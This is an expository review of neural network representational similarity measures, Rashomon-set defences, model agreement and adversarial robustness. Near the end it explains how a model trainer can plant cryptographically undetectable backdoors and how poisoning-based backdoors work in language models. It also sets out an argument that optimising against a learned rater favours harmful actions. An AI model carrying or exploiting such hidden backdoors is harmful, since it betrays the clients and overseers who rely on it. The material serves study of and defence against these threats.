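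Suppose two networks receive the same n inputs. The outputs of a layer in the first network form a table R, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and those of the second network form a table R′. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, use four measures to compare such tables, including the popular centered kernel alignment, or CKA. After subtracting each column's average, it is

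CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R′ᵀR′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of R′ᵀR shows how strongly a neuron in one network varies together with a neuron in the other. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Reordering the neurons, rotating the whole representation or multiplying it by a constant doesn't change the score.

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. For each input i, let N(i) be the k inputs whose representations lie closest to its own in the first network, and N′(i) the k closest in the second. Then

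overlap = average over i of |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

(Klabunde and colleagues divide by the number of inputs that appear in either set, so five shared neighbours out of ten count as 5/15 instead of 5/10.)

CKA depends on all the distances between inputs, but mostly on the large ones, while overlap depends only on which inputs are close together. Two examples with a single neuron per layer, where CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation, show how far the measures can disagree.

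- Network A gives three cats the values 0, 1 and 3 and three dogs the values 100, 101 and 103. Network B gives the same cats 0, 3 and 1 and the same dogs 100, 103 and 101. CKA is 0.999, but no animal has the same nearest neighbour in both networks.
- Network A gives four pairs of similar photographs the values 0 and 1, 10 and 11, 20 and 21, and 30 and 31. Network B keeps each pair together but gives the four pairs 10 and 11, 30 and 31, 0 and 1, and 20 and 21. Every photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but CKA is practically zero.

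Neither measure tests whether two networks give the same outputs. Suppose a layer passes on two uncorrelated values, u₁ and u₂, with equal variance. One network stores them as (10u₁, u₂) and another as (u₁, 10u₂), and each divides the enlarged value by 10 in its last layer. The networks give identical outputs for every input, but the CKA between the layers that store these values is 0.02.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain that correct outputs alone never determine a network's representation, however many examples there are, because a linear last layer can undo any invertible change to it. To find out what does determine it, they trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs at any sample size had closely matching representations, and neither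 did any of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data, so the geometry depended on the random start. With a penalty, the representations reliably matched from about 4,000 examples, because the data and the penalty together determined the geometry.

Shi and colleagues had predicted that image classifiers trained without the penalty would not reliably agree on nearest neighbours. But all 96 pairs trained this way on 250,000 images agreed within the tolerance set in advance.

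### Two seeds on and off the data

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. In the layer before the output, the CKA between their representations of CIFAR-10 images was 0.967, so the starting weights hardly affected the representation.

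They then checked whether the two networks ignore the same changes to an image. They made metamers of 1,000 photographs for the first network, then used CKA to compare the second network's representations of the photographs with its representations of the metamers. A score of 1 would mean the second network ignores the same changes as the first.

The score was only 0.605 in one direction and 0.562 in the other. The two directions can differ because one network may ignore everything that another ignores without the reverse being true, as when the first network gives the same output for every input. The two ResNets also gave the metamers the same label only 52% of the time in one direction and 35% in the other.

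The two-weight classifiers A and B are an extreme case of this, since they agree on all the data but only A ignores x₂. High CKA on test images is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute the same function on other inputs.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which extends the claim of shared representations beyond networks that differ only in seed. It holds that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data converge toward a "shared statistical model of reality". On this view, a photograph and its caption are two records of the same world, and a network that models either well enough must capture the same structure. Convergence should therefore increase as models become larger and more capable.

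The main evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" comes from comparing vision models with language models. The researchers gave the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the matching captions. For each image, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours had captions that were also among the ten nearest to its own caption. The overlap was larger for language models that performed better. If the hypothesis is right, the random seed and the architecture matter less as networks improve, because the world the data describe determines the representation.

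Huh and colleagues noted that their result depends on how alignment is measured. With CKA they found only "a very weak trend of alignment between models", as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) recall in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*.

### Correcting for chance

Even unrelated representations can have a high CKA. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the average score after someone shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the images:

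average CKA by chance = √(D₁ · D₂) / (n − 1)

D₁ and D₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two representations. With 1,024 inputs, the chance score is about 0.03 if D₁ and D₂ are both 30, and 0.29 if both are 300. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours, regardless of the number of dimensions.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that chance makes larger models look more alike than they are. Larger models have wider layers, which raises the CKA score expected by chance. They also have more layers. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. The more pairs they compare, the higher that score will be by chance.

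Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects in one procedure. They shuffle the captions, search all the layer pairs again and record the highest score. After many repetitions, they take the value τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original highest score, or zero if s is below τ.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no similarity after calibration, so the models placed the same inputs near each other but at different distances. The researchers therefore propose a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge only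 in their local neighbourhoods.

### A dispute about the correction

Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold τ tends to follow the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the best score. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30. After calibration, the small model scores 0.33 and the larger one 0.29, so their order reverses.

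They found this pattern in real models. The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and language model size, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as CKA. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers (the middle or the last), the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

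That conclusion seems fair, but their results don't establish global convergence either. Two of the families contain only three model sizes. For LLaMA-1, the trend also reversed when they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, contrary to their prediction. Even the local trend depends on how researchers prepare the representations. When Shi and colleagues rescaled each BLOOMZ representation to length 1 without first clipping extreme values, the trends at the middle layers went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest-neighbour overlap.

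The overlap between vision and language models is also small. A typical pair shared 9.1% of the ten nearest neighbours on a set of 256 captioned photographs, and 0.85% on a set of 16,384. Both figures are above chance, which is 3.9% for the smaller set and 0.06% for the larger one. An image's ten nearest neighbours resemble it much more closely in a large collection, and the two kinds of model mostly differ on such fine distinctions. Four pairs of Pythia language models that differed only in seed showed almost no decline in overlap over the same range. Changing the seed therefore preserves much more of the fine structure than changing the kind of data does.

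### Relations converge more than distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are related, whereas CKA is global and depends on distances. To separate the two differences, the paper adds a global measure that depends only on which inputs are related. For each model, it builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every input, and then counts the links that two models' trees share.

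This overlap also grew with model size after calibration. You et al. then also compared the lengths of the shared links, giving a link less weight the more its two lengths differed. In one setting, a 10% difference reduced the weight to about 39%. The local score fell to 39.2% of its original value and the global score to 34.9%. Such weights necessarily lower the scores, but the growth with model size also weakened at both scales. They conclude that models converge much more in their relations, both local and global, than in their distances.

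The evidence for global relations is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of those that vision and language models share, so the new measure mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap. The remaining links agreed more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but this agreement showed no clear trend with model size.

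Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for why networks can agree on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them. In their model, each input has a few attributes, and a network represents it as a sum of one vector per attribute, plus noise. An input's attributes are the same for every network, but how strongly each attribute counts depends on the network. Inputs that share many attributes therefore end up close together in every good network, but the exact distances differ. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on frequent words than on rare ones, as expected if more data reduces the noise. Frequent words differ from rare ones in other ways too, so this correlation does not establish that more data causes the greater agreement.

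### Untrained language models

Similarity between trained networks need not come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while versions of the same models with random weights averaged 0.864. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for untrained ones (0.592). The models are all transformers, which apparently makes their representations similar from the start, and training then makes them less similar.

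These numbers need some caution. For trained models, Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.897 on the questions that most models got wrong and 0.830 on those that most got right, which is hard to reconcile with an overall 0.612. They also did not correct CKA for chance, and training can change the chance level by changing the effective number of dimensions. But even if the higher figures are right, they are about equal to the figure for untrained models, so the learned part of the similarity is hard to detect.

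The same study gives little reason to treat similar representations as a sign of similar answers. CKA was 0.906 on questions that two models answered the same way and 0.951 on questions they answered differently. It was highest, at 0.959, when both were wrong. One would expect the opposite if models became alike by learning the truth about the world. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that models that succeed at arithmetic must work alike because there are few correct ways to do it.

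### Whether robustness narrows the set of solutions

Adversarially trained networks share a larger fraction of their weak points than ordinary networks do, perhaps because they have fewer cues to choose from. Their representations may be more alike for the same reason. *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest version of this claim, proposing that robust networks learn similar representations whatever their architecture, starting weights or training settings. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the paper found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks with different architectures had highly similar representations and relied on similar features, while ordinary networks did not.

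Nanda and colleagues found a similar effect in two ResNet-18s trained from different seeds. When they trained both networks adversarially, the score for shared invariances rose from about 0.6 to 0.93, and the networks gave about 90% of the metamers the same label. Plain CKA did not reflect this increase and fell slightly, from 0.967 to 0.937.

Klabunde and colleagues repeated the work of Jones and colleagues with four similarity measures and three data sets. They trained up to seven convolutional architectures against perturbations with a maximum L2 norm from 0 to 3, or from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. On the full ImageNet, the networks' representations became more similar by all four measures as this maximum grew. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only nearest-neighbour overlap was significantly related to robustness. The effect that Jones and colleagues found therefore depends on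 the data set.

The researchers used inverted images to check whether networks rely on the same features. To make one, they chose a target photograph and altered a photograph from another class until a network represented the two almost identically, much as Ilyas and colleagues did for their robust training set. The inverted image contains the features of the target that this network uses, without others that usually accompany them. For example, inverting a picture of a fish with two robust networks added the fish's fins and texture to the starting photograph, but not the dark background. A second network that relies on the same features should respond to the inverted image as the first one does.

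Agreement on inverted images and the similarity of representations both rose with robustness on every data set where Klabunde and colleagues report them. This result partly overlaps with what is already known about transfer. An inverted image made for an ordinary network looks almost the same as the starting photograph, so the change to the photograph is in effect an adversarial perturbation, and such perturbations often fail on another architecture.

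On ordinary photographs, the networks' predictions agreed less as robustness rose. Lower accuracy explains at least part of this. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.8% without adversarial training to 62.8% with training against the largest perturbations, and networks that make more mistakes usually disagree more. Klabunde and colleagues respond that the accuracies would have allowed much more agreement than they observed, but acknowledge that agreement rose relative to the range the accuracies allow. The drop in agreement alone is poor evidence that robust networks have become less alike, though it does show that similar representations had not made their predictions converge.

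### Similar representations, different answers

Two networks that represent an input identically can still classify it differently if their last layers differ slightly. Suppose both represent a picture as (0.50, 0.45), where the first number stands for cat-like features and the second for dog-like ones. One network compares the two numbers directly and outputs "cat". The other multiplies the second number by 1.2 before comparing them, which raises it to 0.54, so it outputs "dog".

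Klabunde and colleagues found signs of this in their most robust ImageNet networks. They first looked at whether two networks' representations differ more on images the networks label differently. By three of the four measures, the representations were slightly more similar on those images. By the fourth, nearest-neighbour overlap, they were less similar, but the typical difference was less than one neighbour in ten.

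They then removed each network's last layer, kept everything else fixed, and trained a new last layer on the ordinary ImageNet photographs. The new classifiers agreed more often than the original robust networks did, and more often than ordinary networks, except in pairs that included the poorly performing ResNet-18. They were also less accurate and less robust than the originals, which one would expect to increase disagreement. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the representations become similar only late in training, which leaves the last layers too little time to settle on similar solutions. The change from perturbed to ordinary training images may also have contributed.

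The result counts against the claim that the data determine one network, even for the robust ImageNet networks, which fit that claim best. Training gave them similar representations but different last layers, and the last layers affect the answers. The data may still have been enough to determine those layers. Once the representation is fixed, the usual loss for a linear last layer is convex, so different runs can't end up in separate local minima. The new last layers were trained on the same photographs and agreed more, so some of the original disagreement must have come from how the networks were trained.

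Independently trained networks can still represent the same image differently. Nanda and colleagues also searched for images that one network represents almost exactly like a given photograph and the other represents as differently as possible. On these images, the score for shared invariances was below 0.1, both for a pair of ordinary networks and for a pair of adversarially trained ones.

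## What can be done when one model cannot be trusted on accuracy alone

Test accuracy gives a good estimate of how often a network errs on images from the same source as the test set. If a network is right on 9,500 of 10,000 random test images, its true error rate is very likely between 4.6% and 5.4%. But this average doesn't show how the network handles images from other sources, which individual images it gets wrong, or what it does on inputs that would almost never occur by chance. Adversarial perturbations produce inputs of this last kind. If one input in a billion triggers a failure, a test on 10,000 images has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one.

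A developer who needs more than high average accuracy can keep several models, try to make training produce more similar models, or add requirements that an accurate model may not meet.

### Averaging and abstaining

Combining the scores of several networks removes some of the mistakes they don't share. In the experiment by Kiss and colleagues, combining just two networks raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 0.8 percentage points.

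The system can also decline to answer when its networks disagree. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50s that each mislabelled 24.1% of ImageNet pictures, and pairs of them disagreed on 16.0%. A system that abstains whenever two of them disagree would label 84% of pictures and leave the other 16% for someone to handle. The two networks give the same wrong label to between 8.1% and 16.1% of all pictures, depending on how often both are wrong when they disagree. The error rate on the pictures the system labels would therefore fall to between 9.6% and 19.2%.

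Neither method offers much protection against an attacker. When Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks, perturbations aimed at all twelve still caused a 91.1% error rate. Abstention fails if a perturbation produces the same wrong label on every network. It also lets an attacker stop the system from answering by pushing an image across just one network's boundary.

### Switching models after an attack

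In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues studied a different defence, which they call reactive robustness. The developer keeps many models of nearly equal accuracy and deploys one. If an attack on that model succeeds, the developer replaces it with another that makes different mistakes, without retraining.

Most of the experiments used sparse decision trees, which classify a record through a short sequence of yes-or-no questions. The researchers computed the Rashomon set for six datasets, on tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested or a borrower will default. Each Rashomon set contained between about 100,000 and 1.5 million trees. The researchers also tested small neural networks and ten image classifiers.

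A single tree is easy to fool. Take the rule "if there are no earlier arrests, predict no new arrest; otherwise predict one". Changing one feature reverses every answer. Hsu and colleagues proved that if an attacker may flip a few features, a short list of such rules can stay accurate only when one class is rare. When they attacked trees individually on three of the data sets, flipping one feature per record lowered accuracy by at least 60 percentage points for every tree but one. (These changes aren't always small in the sense that matters for images. A defendant with earlier arrests really does differ from one without, so the correct answer may change too.)

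Switching can help only if the replacement disagrees with the attacked model. For an attacked model f̂, a replacement f and any set of perturbed inputs,

|error of f − error of f̂| ≤ share of the perturbed inputs on which f and f̂ disagree

If the attacked model is wrong on 60% of the perturbed inputs and the replacement disagrees with it on 10%, the replacement is wrong on at least 50%. But more disagreement doesn't guarantee fewer errors, because the replacement may be wrong where the attacked model was right.

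For linear classifiers, the angle between the weight vectors determines how much of an attack carries over. If an attacker moves an input by a distance η in the worst direction for weights ŵ, the score that another classifier w gives to the correct label falls by

η · ‖w‖ · cos(w, ŵ)

An attack of length 0.2 on classifier B, with weights (1, 10), lowers B's score at (1, 0) from 1 to −1.01. The same attack lowers the score of classifier A, with weights (1, 0), only to 0.98. Replacing B with A would defeat the attack, but replacing it with a classifier with weights (1, 9) would not.

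Hsu and colleagues attacked the best tree in each set and tested the others on the perturbed records. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on ordinary records tended to do better on the perturbed ones. The rank correlation was above 0.7 for four of the six data sets and weaker for the other two, where the trees may have been less varied.

The ten image classifiers recognised animals and shared one pretrained transformer, but relied on different intermediate concepts. Hsu and colleagues attacked each in turn using PGD with a budget of 8/255. Average accuracy was 97.27% on ordinary photographs. On the perturbed photographs, it was 43.95% for the classifier under attack and 61.68% for the other nine. Switching from the attacked classifier to another therefore recovered an average of 17.73 percentage points, a third of the loss, but the system was still wrong on 38% of the perturbed photographs.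 The attack used only ten steps, so these figures don't show how accurate the classifiers would be under a stronger one.

Switching also requires someone to notice the attack. In some of the experiments, Hsu and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever model did best on the perturbed data. A developer needs correct labels for some attacked inputs to identify that model.

### What a collection of models reveals

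Revealing many models gives away information about the training data. Hsu and colleagues analysed someone who averages the predictions of m models drawn at random from a set of N, in order to estimate the true probability p of a positive label for a given input. The expected error of the estimate is at most

√( (p − μ)² + σ²(N − m) / ((N − 1)m) )

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the predictions across the whole set. Suppose μ equals p and 1,000 models split evenly on the input, so that σ² is 0.25. The bound is 0.5 for one model and about 0.05 for a hundred. Models that all agreed would reveal no more together than one does alone, so the variety that makes switching useful also makes disclosure riskier.

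Hsu and colleagues tested this with an attack that reconstructs training records from a group of trees. They trained the trees on 100 records and revealed up to 200 trees. Reconstruction was more accurate when the trees differed more in their predictions, and more accurate still when they were spread evenly across the set. The researchers also set an illustrative limit on how far the reconstruction error could fall, and compared it with the point at which extra trees stopped adding much robustness. For the re-arrest data, only two trees could be revealed within this limit, although robustness kept improving noticeably up to seven. For the diabetes data, 120 trees could be revealed, but twelve gave most of the robustness benefit.

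Learning the general pattern in the data is different from learning whether a particular person's record was used. Hsu and colleagues proved that if K of n training records change, every model in the old Rashomon set belongs to the new one once the tolerance grows by 2K/n. With 45,000 records, changing one person's record requires an increase of less than 0.00005, so the set reveals little about that person. With the 100 records used in the reconstruction experiment, the increase is 0.02, as large as the tolerance itself.

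A similar theorem covers changes in the inputs the model receives. Models within half the tolerance of the best model stay within the full tolerance if the distribution of inputs changes very little. For a tolerance of 0.02, the change can be at most 0.00005 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. That limit is far too strict to cover a change such as a new type of hospital camera. Even within the limit, the theorem guarantees only that the models stay close to the best available model, which may itself perform worse on the new inputs.

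### An attacker who targets every model

If an attacker knows several of the models, they can look for one perturbation that fools them all. Hsu and colleagues tested this on up to ten trees chosen for their variety. The joint attack was stronger across the group than an attack on a single tree, but it weakened as the number of trees grew. They conclude that an attacker facing a varied set must choose between a strong attack on a few models and a weak one on many. They add that joint attacks require a lot of computation, because the time their own search takes grows exponentially with the number of trees.

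Only trees require that much computation, because they have no gradients. For neural networks, an attacker can add up the losses of all the models and follow the gradient of the sum, which takes only a few times as much computation as attacking one. Liu and colleagues used such a search on ImageNet classifiers. Variety among the models can even help the attacker. Hsu and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues (2025) in which perturbations made against a more diverse group of networks transferred better to other networks.

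Hsu and colleagues also proved two bounds for a system that takes a majority vote. Suppose the attack fools each of k models with probability at most p, where p is below one half. If the failures are independent, the attack fools the majority with probability at most

(2√(p(1 − p)))^k

For p = 0.2, this is about 9% with 11 models and 0.001% with 51. But if the failures of any two models may have a correlation of up to ρ, the bound never falls below

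p(1 − p)ρ / (p(1 − p)ρ + (½ − p)²)

no matter how many models vote. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, that is 15%, hardly better than the 20% for one model. With ρ = 0.5, it is 47%, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful. Networks that differ only in random seed share about two-thirds of their weak points under PGD at 8/255, which makes independence a poor assumption. A joint attack can also push p above one half, and then neither bound applies.

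Keeping several models therefore helps most against an attacker who knows only one of them, and against mistakes that vary between training runs. It helps much less with weaknesses that come from the data or the architecture.

### Training models that agree

Instead of exploiting disagreement, a developer can try to reduce it. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove limits on how far two independently trained models can disagree. They consider models that predict a number, and measure disagreement as the average squared difference between the predictions:

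D(f₁, f₂) = average of (f₁(x) − f₂(x))²

Their method compares the two models with a third, f̄, whose prediction is the average of theirs. With MSE standing for mean squared error,

D(f₁, f₂) = 2 · (MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 · MSE(f̄))

For example, let the correct answer be 10 and the predictions 8 and 14. The squared errors are 4 and 16, the average prediction of 11 has a squared error of 1, and the formula gives 2 × (4 + 16 − 2) = 36, which is the square of 14 − 8. So if averaging two models would hardly reduce the error, their predictions must already be close.

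This becomes a guarantee for neural networks because two networks with n hidden neurons each can run side by side inside a network with 2n. Let R(n) be the lowest error any ReLU network with n hidden neurons can reach. The average of two such networks has an error of at least R(2n). If both networks come within ε of R(n), then

D(f₁, f₂) ≤ 4 · (R(n) − R(2n) + ε)

The networks may have different architectures, training samples and random seeds. The result depends on whether doubling their size would still reduce the error. Eaton and colleagues suggest that developers measure the error at successively doubled sizes and choose a size where it has levelled off. They prove similar results for regression trees of limited depth and for two methods that combine many simple models.

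The guarantee is useful only when these numbers are small. Suppose the labels lie between 0 and 1, doubling the network reduces the best error from 0.050 to 0.045, and training comes within 0.001 of the best. Then D is at most 0.024, so predictions can typically differ by 0.15. Eaton and colleagues point out that error often falls as a power of network size, with an exponent between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. The part of the bound that depends on size then shrinks at the same rate. Halving that part takes a network four times as large if the exponent is 0.5, and about a million times as large if it is 0.05.

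Models that agree can still be wrong. Eaton and colleagues give the example of a system that combines k models drawn at random from a large pool, where almost all the models are useless and a very rare one is perfect. Until k is large enough to include the rare model, two independent systems will nearly always agree while both are badly wrong. The error curve is flat over this range, so the guarantee holds even though the predictions are poor.

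The theorem also covers only average behaviour on ordinary inputs. Classifiers A and B agree on all their training points but give different answers at (1, −0.2). Even on ordinary inputs, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly equal but lead to different labels if the cut-off is 0.5. For the theorem to apply, the networks must also come close to the lowest possible error for their size, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. The result helps explain why networks trained with different seeds behave similarly on ordinary images, but it has no bearing on where their adversarial weak points are.

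### Adding requirements

A requirement helps determine the model that training returns if it excludes some of the models that fit the data equally well. In the two-weight example, with w₁ fixed at 1, we can compare how much different requirements exclude by looking at which values of w₂ each one leaves possible.

| Requirement | Values of w₂ that remain |
|---|---|
| Correct on both training points | all |
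| Also correct at (1, −0.2) | below 5 |
| Also correct at (1, 0.2) | between −5 and 5 |
| Correct under every L∞ change smaller than 0.2 | between −4 and 4 |
| Correct under every L∞ change smaller than 0.5 | between −1 and 1 |

The two extra points are stress tests. Testing only at (1, −0.2) rules out B but not its mirror image, (1, −10), which fails at (1, 0.2). A stress test removes the ambiguity on the kind of input it contains but may not remove it on other kinds. In the BERT experiments, too, a model's score on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its score on another.

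Stress tests are still useful for choosing between training runs. Accuracy on pixelated pictures varied by about 11 points across 50 seeds, so a developer who expects pixelated pictures can train several networks and keep the one that handles them best. This doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, but it can't fix a defect that every run shares. If all the training photographs of cancerous skin contain surgical ink, the developer needs photographs of cancerous skin without it.

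Adversarial training aims for correct predictions under every change within a perturbation budget, rather than only at a few chosen points. This removes much of the ambiguity close to the training data, including some that stress tests would miss. It also rejects fragile cues that the data support, which is why it can lower ordinary accuracy. Ambiguity outside the budget remains. In the table, a classifier with w₂ = 3.9 meets the requirement for a budget of 0.2 but fails at (1, −0.3). Because training uses a limited search on a limited set of images, some changes within the budget still fool the network on many new images.

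A certified bound proves that no change within the budget alters the answer for a particular input, so a stronger attack within that budget cannot succeed. It doesn't show that the answer is correct, and it doesn't cover other norms or larger changes. Certification can also help a developer choose between seeds. Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks differed consistently in how many images a verifier could prove safe, so picking the best one would have improved certification on new images too. Randomized smoothing can compute a bound for each new image when the system classifies it, so the developer doesn't have to rely on a sample of test images.

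### A limit on what testing can reveal

The problems described so far arise from training by accident, but whoever trains a model can also plant one deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that decides on loans. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications, but the company has added a backdoor. With a secret key, the company can get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. Every application then has an adversarial perturbation that only the holder of the key can find.

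Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such a backdoor can be undetectable in two senses. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems.

- If the bank can only submit inputs and look at the answers, any classifier can have a backdoor that the bank can't detect. No efficient test will find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.
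- For certain training methods, the bank can't detect the backdoor even with all the weights and the training data. These methods use a random first layer, and the company follows them exactly except that it doesn't make the random choices honestly.

The second result concerns the random choices that a seed normally controls. Two networks can have the same architecture, training data and accuracy, and pass the same efficient tests, even though one has a weakness at every input that someone knows how to exploit. The proof covers simple networks with one hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

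They call the result a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and an undetectable backdoor existed for that method. A correct, efficient verifier would never approve the backdoored classifier. If it often approved the honest one, its verdicts would expose the backdoor, which is undetectable by assumption. So the verifier would rarely approve the honest classifier either, even though it is robust. Successful proofs still hold, though. If a verifier proves that no change within the budget alters a network's answer for a given image, then no backdoor within that budget works on that image.

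Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The company could prove that it ran the agreed training method with properly random choices. This would take much more computation than training alone, and it wouldn't help a client who relies on the company to choose the method. The client could train the network a little further, but some of these backdoors survive that. Adding random noise to each input can work if the client knows how large the hidden change is, but a company that knows what noise the client will add can design the backdoor to withstand it.

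Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, develop another way to remove a backdoor without finding it. They work out the answer for one input from the model's answers to other, random inputs. If the correct function f is linear, for example, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. A client who picks r at random can submit x + r and r instead of x, and these two inputs are very unlikely to trigger the backdoor. The method works, and runs efficiently, when the correct labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one other simple type. It is not known whether it extends to the kinds of function common in real data. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), which studies a different version of the problem, finds that the available data can contain enough information to defend the model even when no efficient algorithm can use it.

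The danger also depends on how the attacker installs the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can affect training only through the labels of some of the examples. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn from those labels a rule for which inputs trigger it. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule this way that is too hard for the defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments with four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

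That argument requires the defender to have labelled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be very hard to get. It also excludes attackers who control the random choices or write the weights directly, as in the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues. So a client can't use tests on the finished model as a substitute for trusting whoever trained it. Control over the training process, including its randomness, provides evidence that is unavailable from those tests.

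### The dispute about more capable systems

People also disagree about whether adversarial perturbations show that trained AI systems learn something other than what their designers intended, and whether this would still be true of far more capable systems. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, named the difficulty of making machine learning robust as one of two critical points on which he disagreed with Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment.

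In the pessimistic argument, an AI system uses a learned model to rate possible actions and picks the one with the highest rating. Even if the model is right about nearly every ordinary action, this search will favour unusual actions that the model rates too highly, much as a gradient attack finds the pixels that mislead a classifier. Suppose one action in a billion is excellent, and one in a million is harmful but receives the same top rating. The ratings are very rarely wrong, yet among the actions with the top rating, harmful ones outnumber excellent ones by a thousand to one.

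Optimists reply that adversarial training can bring a network's judgement closer to people's. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues trained a classifier on perturbed digits. Fooling it required large changes, many of which made sense to a person, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 so that it looked like a 4 or a 7. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo perturbed photographs to fool adversarially trained networks, then showed them to people for up to 0.8 seconds. Perturbations with an L2 norm of 30 often changed which animal people reported, while random changes of the same size had no effect. These perturbations were fairly small, since two unrelated ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130.

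These results are good evidence that the gap between networks and people isn't fixed, but they don't show that it has closed. Finding perturbations that fool both doesn't establish how many fool only the network. The best CIFAR-10 network from Bartoldson and colleagues still makes genuine errors on about 19% of test images under attack.

The more serious doubt is whether adversarial training carries over from images to actions. It needs a limit on how much an input can be altered, set so that the correct label stays the same. For photographs, a small limit on changes in pixel values is reasonable. Plans have no comparable measure, since changing one detail can turn a good outcome into a terrible one. Asking people to judge each altered plan would be slow, and the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues suggest that optimised inputs can mislead people too.

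It is also unclear what kind of failure the perturbations represent. If non-robust features predict the labels, the network has learned what its training rewarded, and the fault lies in the task. But that can't be the whole explanation. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to separate two concentric spheres. The correct rule was simple and the labels were perfect, yet a network trained on a million points learned a distorted boundary. KataGo, a program that learned Go largely by playing against itself, also has weaknesses that an opponent can exploit, although winning is an exact goal and its training didn't depend on human labels.

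Image generators produce convincing faces without anyone specifying that a face has nostrils, which shows that training can capture many details nobody wrote down. People sometimes cite this as a reason for optimism, but it provides little evidence about how a search for outputs that score higher than anything in the training data would turn out. A generator that produces typical faces is working close to its training data, where ordinary classifiers are reliable too.
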